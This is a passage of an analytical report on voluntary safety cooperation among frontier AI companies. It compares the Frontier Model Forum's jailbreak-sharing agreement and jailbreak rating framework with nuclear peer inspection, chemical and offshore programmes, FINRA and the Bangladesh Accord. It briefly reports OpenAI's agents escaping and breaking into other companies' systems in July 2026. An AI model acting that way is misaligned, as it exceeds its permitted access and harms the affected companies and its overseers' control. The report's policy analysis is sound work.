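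The Forum is also very small. In the year to June 2024 it received $2 million in membership fees and spent about $1 million, including $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising, according to its tax return, which Siviq reproduces. Its revenue rose to $3 million the following year. Both totals fit a fee of $500,000 per member. By comparison, FINRA's budget is more than $3 million a day. The members spend billions of dollars on computing, so they could easily pay for a much larger Forum.

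The Forum's most distinctive achievement is an agreement to share sensitive information, which all the members signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with a model.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

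Members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and guidance and test data that came out of the exchange. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share.

Members protect their own products by taking part, as they do when they exchange information about model copying, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. A company has much less reason to tell its rivals that it cut a test short. The three categories cover dangers in models and attacks on them, but not a company's own conduct. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might count as a capability of concern, but the agreement is voluntary, so OpenAI could decide what to share.

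The same is true of what companies tell governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says such exchanges may be informal and depend on "mutual agreement about what is useful to share". If a regulator learns only what a company agrees to share, it will probably get the least information when it needs it most.

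The Forum has also published guidance on how to test models for dangerous abilities, set thresholds for biological risk and use outside assessors. It helps run the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme paid for by its founders and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One project it supported produced a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Companies and researchers can use that test even if they disagree with each other's safety policies.

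In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a common scale for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Assessors score how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it has invited comments until 21 December.

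The Forum cannot make a member follow any of this guidance. Its three mandates are to identify good practice, advance safety science and help people share information, and none gives it the power to inspect members, fine them or delay their releases. When Anthropic gave up its safety guarantee, the Forum had no authority to demand an explanation.

### Would another body help?

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's Chinese account of the article, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such organisations really solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new ones in response to public worry about risk.

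This is the opinion of one anonymous person, but the Forum's history gives it some support. Its founders responded to the worries of 2023 by creating a body that has done useful technical work but has no power over them. A second body with the same powers would probably achieve much the same. The scepticism is less convincing when applied to a body that could inspect and penalise its members, because the Forum has never been able to do either.

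Adding outside members to a joint body is not enough to make companies act differently either. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members now also include universities, charities and news organisations. It has published guidance on synthetic media and on releasing powerful models safely. But the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the partnership changed how member companies behaved. Civil society groups could take part in the discussions but could not make companies act on them.

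### Why formats are easier than restraint

Rival AI companies agree quickly on some things. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it within six months. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, so that no single company would control it.

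The incentives explain the speed. Suppose two companies each gain 5 if their products use the same format and 1 if they do not. Once one has chosen a format, the other does best by choosing the same one. They may argue about whose format to use, but once they agree, neither gains by abandoning it. Others would also notice at once if a company switched, because its product would stop working with theirs, so the agreement needs no inspections or fines. Restraint, by contrast, can put companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

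This probably helps explain why labelling did so well in the White House study. Six of the eight companies that made audio or image models helped lead the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a shared format for recording where a file came from. A label is more useful when other companies' software can read it.

Shared measurements are harder than formats because companies can gain by cheating on them. MLCommons, an industry consortium founded in 2020, runs the MLPerf tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. Good results help sell chips, so companies that submit results review each other's entries before publication, and MLCommons can reject entries that break the rules. Rivals have the expertise to spot a trick and a commercial reason to report it. But submitting to MLPerf is voluntary, and a poor result does not stop a company from selling its product.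 MLCommons also publishes AILuminate, a safety test that covers 12 kinds of harmful response.

Technical agreements can still make restraint easier to enforce. If the Frontier Model Forum's members had a reliable scale for rating how dangerous jailbreaks are, they could promise to fix every jailbreak in the most dangerous category within a set number of days. Outside testers could check whether the members had kept that promise, which isn't possible with a promise to act "where appropriate".

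## Setting up inspection by peers: nuclear power, chemicals and offshore drilling

Even a precise promise needs someone able to check it, and in a highly technical industry, most people with the necessary knowledge work for the companies themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear operators addressed this by sending engineers to inspect each other's plants. Chemical companies and offshore drillers also set up safety programmes after disasters, but they relied much less on peer inspection and achieved less.

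### How nuclear operators inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how utilities that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" realised that one careless operator could ruin them all.

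The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for drilling. Its *Changing Business as Usual* describes how the inspections worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites and INPO visited each site every two years.

1. INPO assembles a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for this one inspection. Those who join for one inspection cannot come from the company under inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant.
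2. The inspectors spend two weeks on site. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, look at maintenance and training, and observe a reactor starting up or shutting down if they can. They avoid checklists, which encourage a plant to tick boxes.
3. They write their report in about a week and may spend another going through it with INPO's president. The plant replies with a plan for fixing each problem, and INPO often arranges help from other stations.
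4. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants get a 1, slightly more get a 2, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4.
5. At a conference each November, INPO's president takes the 26 chief executives into a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1.

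A poor grade also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly, charges plants with top grades lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and might well lose its cover. No utility had left by 2010.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, does its own inspections. It meets with INPO four times a year, and INPO notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

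All this is expensive. In 2010, INPO had about 400 staff, paid at industry rates, and spent $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor. Its spending was more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's latest reported revenue.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of whether INPO would act against one of its members. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988, and the company's chief operating officer, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

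INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984. A year later they gave it a grade of 5, and Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for operators' errors. INPO inspected again that October and improved the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management and, when that had no effect, told the NRC. In interviews with the company, staff described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

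In Pate's chronology, Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after its first grade of 5 from INPO, and sleeping operators are not mentioned until the NRC acted. This does not support the Oil Spill Commission's account, which says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown and that a grade of 5 triggers one. Whistleblowers seem to have mattered more to the shutdown than the peer inspectors did.

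INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. In August 1987, Pate warned a board committee that any improvements were "not likely to be sustained" because head office had not changed. The executives still told the NRC in September that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman for the NRC's chairman called the chairman's reply "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give".

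INPO gave the plant another 5 that month. In his January letter, Pate wrote that the company had removed operators and plant managers but that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it, writing that it raised "no new substantive issues". Several top executives lost their jobs. According to the NRC, the company produced a comprehensive response in April 1988, after "considerable prodding" from the agency and other outsiders. The plant did not restart until 1989.

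INPO did act against a member, but it took three years, and the decisive pressure came after the regulator had closed the plant. For most of that time, INPO gave its findings to the chief executive, who had the most reason to play them down. Inspectors of AI companies could avoid this mistake by reporting to the whole board from the start.

### Whether the inspections made reactors safer

US reactors have run far better since INPO began. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and 91% in 2010. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but by about 2000 it usually went a year without doing so. The NRC counted more than two significant safety events per reactor in 1985, and fewer than one for every ten reactors by 2000.

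INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how executives responded to pressure from their peers but weaker evidence of how many accidents that pressure prevented, since people in the industry have reason to praise its programme.

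Government regulation is the most serious rival explanation for the improvement in nuclear safety. The NRC tightened its rules and enforcement after Three Mile Island, while INPO was growing. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the improvement further back, to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in individual plants.

Market reform explains some of the extra output but less of the safety record. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity, and a few large firms bought many of them. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that these changes raised output by about 10%, mainly through shorter outages. Most of the fall in automatic shutdowns came before these changes. Owners also closed about a dozen reactors between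 1989 and 1998, including some poor performers, which raised the average performance of the fleet.

High output doesn't prove that a plant is safe, because its owner can also raise output by putting off maintenance. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it delay the inspection that found the damage, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion in earlier years.

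The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably made reactors safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order a plant to close but had trouble matching the industry's expertise, while INPO gave managers detailed advice from people who ran similar plants. The evidence that the two organisations improved safety together is much stronger than the evidence that INPO did so alone.

### What secrecy costs

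INPO shows its grades only to chief executives, site managers and the insurer. When it passes on a lesson from one plant to the others, it removes the plant's name. People are more willing to admit mistakes because their frank answers to inspectors will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

The secrecy that allows this candour also keeps safety information from the public. People living near Peach Bottom in early 1986 could not know that the industry's inspectors had just given the plant their lowest grade. Outsiders also cannot check whether INPO grades plants fairly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some of its inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. An anti-nuclear group sued the NRC to release INPO reports it held, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them secret because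 INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

INPO has sometimes tried to limit how the regulator uses information too. In a letter to the NRC, INPO (1989) objected to the agency's use of performance indicators to compare plants and put pressure on utilities. It had an arguable case, since a plant under pressure to improve one number may neglect what that number doesn't measure. But INPO also compared plants and put pressure on utilities in its own private meetings.

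AI companies would find secrecy harder to maintain and justify. Removing a name from a report protects one site among 66, but if the report described a serious failure at one of six AI companies, the other five could probably guess which. The public also has little reason to trust a confidential grade from companies that have dropped earlier promises. A compromise would be to keep what staff tell inspectors confidential but publish the grade and whether the company fixed the problems.

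### Responsible Care, a code without inspectors

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. The programme has ten principles and originally had six codes with more than 100 management practices.

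The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet its duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

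King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports that US plants must file on the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty, and a company's score was the average for its plants.

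Companies in Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies outside it and, in the simpler statistical models, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but this test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that members improved no faster than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so the association could have cited its members' progress as evidence that the programme worked.

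King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen" because a company with a poor record could join, look much like a company with a good one, and escape some of the pressure to improve. The study covers only emissions and explains little of the variation between plants, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Even so, it does not support the idea that meetings and shared norms are enough.

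From 2005, the association required companies to be certified by independent auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants, inside and outside the programme, from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system, and a company can have all the required procedures and still pollute.

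The programme may have done more for safety in its early years. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants appear to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants outside the programme. This would make sense, because companies are more likely to use advice that protects them. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on others.

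AI companies' current arrangements are much more like Responsible Care than INPO, because each company judges whether it has followed its own safety framework. Hiring an auditor to check this would be an improvement, but the chemical studies suggest that it would achieve little unless the framework also required specific results.

### What the oil industry built after Deepwater Horizon

BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The Oil Spill Commission found problems far beyond BP. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

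The commission put part of the blame on the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on the industry's behalf. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. The government then copied many of these standards into its regulations. API also opposed a proposed rule requiring companies to adopt safety management systems. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* records that the regulator tried to introduce this rule from 1991 to 2009 without success.

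World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that Zack Pate, who had written the Peach Bottom letter, and INPO's then president explained INPO's methods to the commission in August 2010. The commission then called on the industry to create a similar safety institute. The institute's own staff and experts on loan from companies would audit each operator, and companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of drilling on the public seabed. Above all, the commission wanted the institute to be separate from API.

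According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API replied that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. The nuclear operators had taken the opposite view after Three Mile Island.

API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and kept it within its own organisation. The centre collects incident data from members and spreads good practice. It accredits commercial auditors instead of sending teams of peers to grade members. The auditors check a company's safety management system and issue certificates. World Oil (2022) counted five accredited audit firms.

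The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated the call for an independent body in 2016. Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016) reports that they suggested separating the centre from API and possibly requiring every offshore company to join. The centre's director replied that the centre had already carried out several of the recommendations and said, "We'd love for everybody to be a member." API's *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS* still describes the centre as API's own.

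Offshore safety has improved since 2010, though much of the improvement came from government. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) lists a new safety agency, compulsory safety management systems and stricter well-control rules, alongside the industry's centre and its new equipment for capping blowouts. But some companies manage risk well and others badly, and the available data are still too immature to estimate the risk of another disaster. Contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore, but the regulator can require safety management systems only from the operators that hire them.

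Companies have been slow to share information about near misses because they worry that lawyers or regulators will use it against them. A voluntary reporting scheme took more than a decade to attract companies that account for 90% of production. The government made a separate scheme for reporting equipment failures compulsory in 2016, and participation in that scheme is much higher.

The centre's data have similar gaps. According to the specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy, the centre has strengthened companies' safety systems, but its reports included only 3 of the 12 work-related deaths in US waters between 2020 and 2024. Most of the deaths left out happened at companies that had not joined the centre, though one in 2024 happened during work for a member. Members accounted for 78% of offshore activity that year, but several major drilling contractors had not joined, including Transocean,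 which had operated the Deepwater Horizon.

According to MMA's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026), the government has also merged the offshore safety agency with the one that leases the seabed to oil companies. Before 2010 a single agency did both jobs, but the government split it up after the spill because the income from leases conflicted with the duty to enforce safety.

### Would peer inspection work for AI companies?

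INPO had several advantages that the chemical and oil programmes lacked. Frontier AI companies share only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Offshore drilling | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's disaster hurts all | Strongly | Mainly through reputation | Yes, though API played it down | For a catastrophe, but less for smaller failures |
| Few members | 26 utilities in 2010 | 130 to 160 companies in the 1990s | About 75 operators, plus contractors | Fewer than ten |
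| Members are not direct rivals | True when INPO began | False | False | False |
| Sites are easy to compare | Mostly | No | No | Partly, but they change within months |
| A regulator that members fear | Yes | Yes, but with no role in the programme | Weak before 2010, stronger afterwards | Not in most countries |

Three Mile Island made people afraid of reactors in general, and no utility could profit by taking over another's customers. An AI accident could harm the whole industry or help a competitor, depending on its size. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, the public had reason to worry about every company that builds agents, but a customer who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to Claude or Gemini within days. After a catastrophe, though, governments would probably restrict all the companies at once. AI companies therefore have much more reason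 to inspect each other's precautions against catastrophe than to help a rival with ordinary faults.

The small number of companies makes it easy to gather their chief executives in one room, but it also means that losing one company would seriously weaken a joint body. A body made up of today's leading companies also would not cover a newcomer. A company needs a licence from the NRC before it can run a reactor, but no US agency licenses the training of a frontier model.

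Rivalry is the most serious obstacle to peer inspection among AI companies. In 1979 utilities had regional monopolies and regulators set their prices, so a visiting engineer learned nothing that could win customers from the host. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn training methods worth billions of dollars. INPO kept working after many reactors began to compete, which is somewhat encouraging. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands, and improved on some measures. But the owners of competing reactors all sell the same product, electricity, and gain few customers by copying a rival's control room.

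AI companies could use inspectors who do not work for a rival, such as former employees, government experts or staff of independent evaluators like METR. These inspectors would leak fewer secrets, but the companies would lose part of what made INPO effective. INPO worked partly because visiting engineers took good ideas back to their own plants, and managers found it harder to dismiss criticism from people who did the same job. A mixed arrangement might keep some of these benefits. Peers could inspect matters with little commercial value, such as how a company protects its model weights or responds to incidents, and independent inspectors could handle anything that reveals how the company trains its models.

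AI models are also harder to compare than reactors. Almost all US power reactors follow one of two basic designs, and inspectors can count how often each one shuts down unexpectedly. AI companies have no accepted equivalent measure, and they may release several new models in the two years between INPO's visits to a plant. But INPO's teams judge the organisation as well as the reactor. Inspectors at an AI company could similarly check whether safety testers got the time that the company's policy promised, whether managers overruled them, and what happened to employees who reported problems, even as the company's models changed.

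The regulator may matter most. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the electric utilities' handling of coal ash shows what can happen without one. When utilities opposed rules on coal ash, the Environmental Protection Agency let them rely on a voluntary plan instead. In December 2008 a dam at a coal plant in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors and belonged to INPO.

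The closest equivalent to the NRC for AI is the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and restrict their sale in Europe. No US agency has comparable powers. If inspectors found an American AI company behaving as Philadelphia Electric did, they could write to its board, but they could not call on a US regulator to make it stop.

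## Giving rules force: law, contract and gatekeepers

An industry body without a regulator behind it can still enforce its rules through law, contract or gatekeepers. US stockbrokers obey their industry's body because the law requires them to belong to it. Clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh signed a contract that lets trade unions take them to arbitration. On the web, gatekeepers can shut a rule-breaker out of the market by refusing to deal with it.

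### Law: how FINRA disciplines a broker

Until 1983, a broker could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and have the SEC supervise it directly. Congress then made membership compulsory, so a firm that dislikes a FINRA rule can no longer resign and stay in business.

FINRA cannot simply impose the rules it writes. It files each proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. When FINRA suspects a violation, the case goes through up to four stages:

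1. FINRA notices a problem through market data, an examination or a complaint. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it processed an average of 885 billion market events a day in 2025. It also carried out 970 risk-based examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for a specific cause.
2. Investigators demand documents and testimony. FINRA can bar a person from the industry just for refusing to answer.
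3. Most firms settle. If a firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry.
4. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 10 for the industry, 11 for the public and one for FINRA's chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, and the board appoints the other governors. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a broker.

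The fees that fund FINRA also need SEC approval. Fines bring in much less, and FINRA may spend them only on specific purposes, such as investor education, so it has little financial reason to punish firms unfairly. High trading volumes brought in so much revenue in 2025 that the board returned $150 million to members.

The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics*, which run to 2024, with figures for 2025 from the annual report and FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

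| Year | Fines (millions) | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $60.7 | 2 | 2 | 246 |
| 2021 | $97.9 | 1 | 3 | 269 |
| 2022 | $64.4 | 7 | 3 | 227 |
| 2023 | $103.2 | 5 | 4 | 178 |
| 2024 | $75.6 | 4 | 4 | 182 |
| 2025 | $74.2 | 1 | 4 | 187 |

The fines up to 2024 include illegal profits that firms had to give up (disgorgement). FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, or about one member in a thousand each year, and barred more than 60 people for every firm it expelled. An AI body with half a dozen members could hardly ever expel one, so it would have even more reason to penalise individual executives.

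### Whether FINRA is too close to the industry

The public majority on FINRA's board is less independent than it looks, according to the *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers. The review found that many public governors had long careers in the securities industry before joining the board, and that few were known mainly as advocates for investors. PIABA's members make their living from disputes with brokers, but FINRA's own list of governors partly supports the complaint. The public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a former technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former senior SEC officials. Their knowledge of the business is useful, but they may also share its assumptions about what is normal.

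FINRA's enforcement also seems to have become less active. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024, although ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that by the same firm's count total fines and repayments rose by 77%. FINRA counts cases differently and gives a much higher number for 2024. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) quotes an analysis that calls the 2025 figures "a significant reining-in" of enforcement, but executives of small firms complain that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back. The totals don't show whether cases fell because FINRA became more lenient, because it concentrated on serious violations, or because brokers behaved better.

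### Alpine's challenge

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has spent years contesting FINRA's power to expel it. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees, making unauthorised trades and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered Alpine to repay more than $2.3 million, stop the violations and leave the industry. Alpine stayed in business while it appealed, and FINRA concluded that it had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, collecting over $4 million in unreasonable charges. In April 2023 FINRA started a fast-track proceeding to expel it.

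Alpine had already sued, arguing that FINRA is unconstitutional whether it is public or private. In Alpine's view, the president should appoint FINRA's officers if it is part of the government, and Congress should not have given it so much power over other businesses if it is private.

In November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit unanimously stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but did not settle the larger questions (Sidley, *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review*, 2024). FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews every fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

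On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body, so the president does not have to appoint its officers, and that its power is lawful because the SEC can overrule it on rules and penalties. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal to the D.C. Circuit, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. The same article quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on evidence that FINRA itself collected.

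Judge Howell did not decide whether firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court. In another 2026 case, the Sixth Circuit ruled that FINRA could discipline a firm owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026).

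FINRA has kept its powers so far, except that it can no longer expel a firm quickly on its own authority. An AI body with similar legal powers would probably face the same restriction in the United States. Unless the agency acted fast, a company could then keep operating a model for a few months during the review, which is a long time in AI.

### Contract: the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank and shops on the lower floors had closed, but managers sent the garment workers back in. Not long before the collapse, auditors had checked two of the building's factories against an industry code.

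Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed alongside eight Bangladeshi unions. About 40 brands joined at first, and eventually more than 200. Brands and unions each had up to three seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair. Brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

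The contract put pressure on factories through the brands, and on brands through the unions:

1. A chief inspector, independent of brands, factories and unions, sends a team to the factory. The steering committee may not interfere with the schedule or the reports unless the inspector is clearly corrupt or incompetent.
2. The inspector gives the report to managers, workers' representatives and brands within two weeks, and publishes it within six, with any repair plan.
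3. The brands that use the factory must make it carry out the repairs by a deadline, and must agree commercial terms that let it afford them.
4. If the factory refuses, the brands warn it and then stop buying from it.
5. If a brand does not do its part, a union can complain to the steering committee, which has 21 days to decide. Either side can then go to binding arbitration, and the winner can enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country.

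By September 2016 the Accord had stopped 41 factories from supplying its brands. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, describe how the threat of losing this business also protected workers who complained. One factory had forced nine workers to resign after union members reported that its floors were overloaded. The Accord ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay or stop supplying Accord brands, and the factory reinstated them. At another factory, managers refused a similar order and the dispute turned violent. The owner closed the factory, so the workers who had reported the danger lost their jobs.

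### What happened when unions took brands to arbitration

The two global federations brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. The arbitrators took office in February 2017 and ruled in September that they could hear the claims. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before the hearing. The cases formally ended in July 2018, after both brands had done what they promised (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018).

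The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, as IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports. Of this, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories. That is roughly $13,000 per factory, too little for much structural work but far more than brands usually paid under voluntary codes.

The settlements showed that the unions could make a brand pay. But because the cases settled, the arbitrators never ruled on how much help a brand owes its suppliers, so other brands learned little about their duties. The arbitrators had also ordered that the brands' names stay secret, which spared both companies bad publicity that might have deterred other brands.

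Researchers writing for LSE interviewed managers of factories in the safety programmes, and none reported receiving a loan or any other help with repair costs. Two arbitrations in five years were evidently not enough to enforce the clause on this help across some 1,600 factories.

### The company-run Alliance

Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies refused to sign the Accord because it was legally binding. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which eventually had 29 members. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories and published the results, but unions could only advise it, and its members were legally bound only to pay their fees.

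The Alliance's results were better than that design might suggest. Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* says that in 2018 the Alliance had completed 93% of repairs, and 428 factories had finished all the material items in their original plans. The Accord had reported about 85% by mid-2018. But the Alliance had fewer factories, and it had dropped 178 of them for making too little progress (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018)). Removing the worst performers raises the average, so the two percentages don't reliably show which programme worked better.

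The Alliance was quicker to help workers who lost their wages when an unsafe factory closed. It paid its share of up to two months' wages from a central fund, often within days. The Accord entitled workers to more but expected employers to pay. When Donaghey and Reinecke were writing, workers had received the full amount at only one of the eight factories that had closed for good. Even some of the Accord's union signatories preferred the Alliance's speed.

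Donaghey and Reinecke, who conducted 69 interviews with people involved in the two programmes, argue that competition raised the standard of both. Journalists and campaigners constantly compared the two, and the Alliance adopted several of the Accord's features to look credible, including a committee for labour representatives and a rule against punishing workers who complained. The Alliance's record is weak evidence that companies can manage without a binding contract, because it might have done less if the Accord had not existed.

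Both programmes covered only their own members' suppliers. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the programmes reached about 63% of workers in export factories.

### How the Accord survived its expiry date

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and most of its members planned to monitor factories through a local organisation. More than 190 brands signed a three-year extension of the Accord, but Bangladesh's High Court ordered the programme to stop work by 30 November 2018. Local factory owners, who had no seat on the Accord's steering committee, also wanted more control. In 2019 the Accord agreed with the factory owners' association to set up a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the inspections in June 2020.

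Unions feared that brands would no longer have binding duties under the new council. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* describes how unions and brands extended the existing agreement in 2021 while they negotiated. The resulting contract, the International Accord, took effect that September. It keeps the brands' obligations enforceable, while the council runs the inspections.

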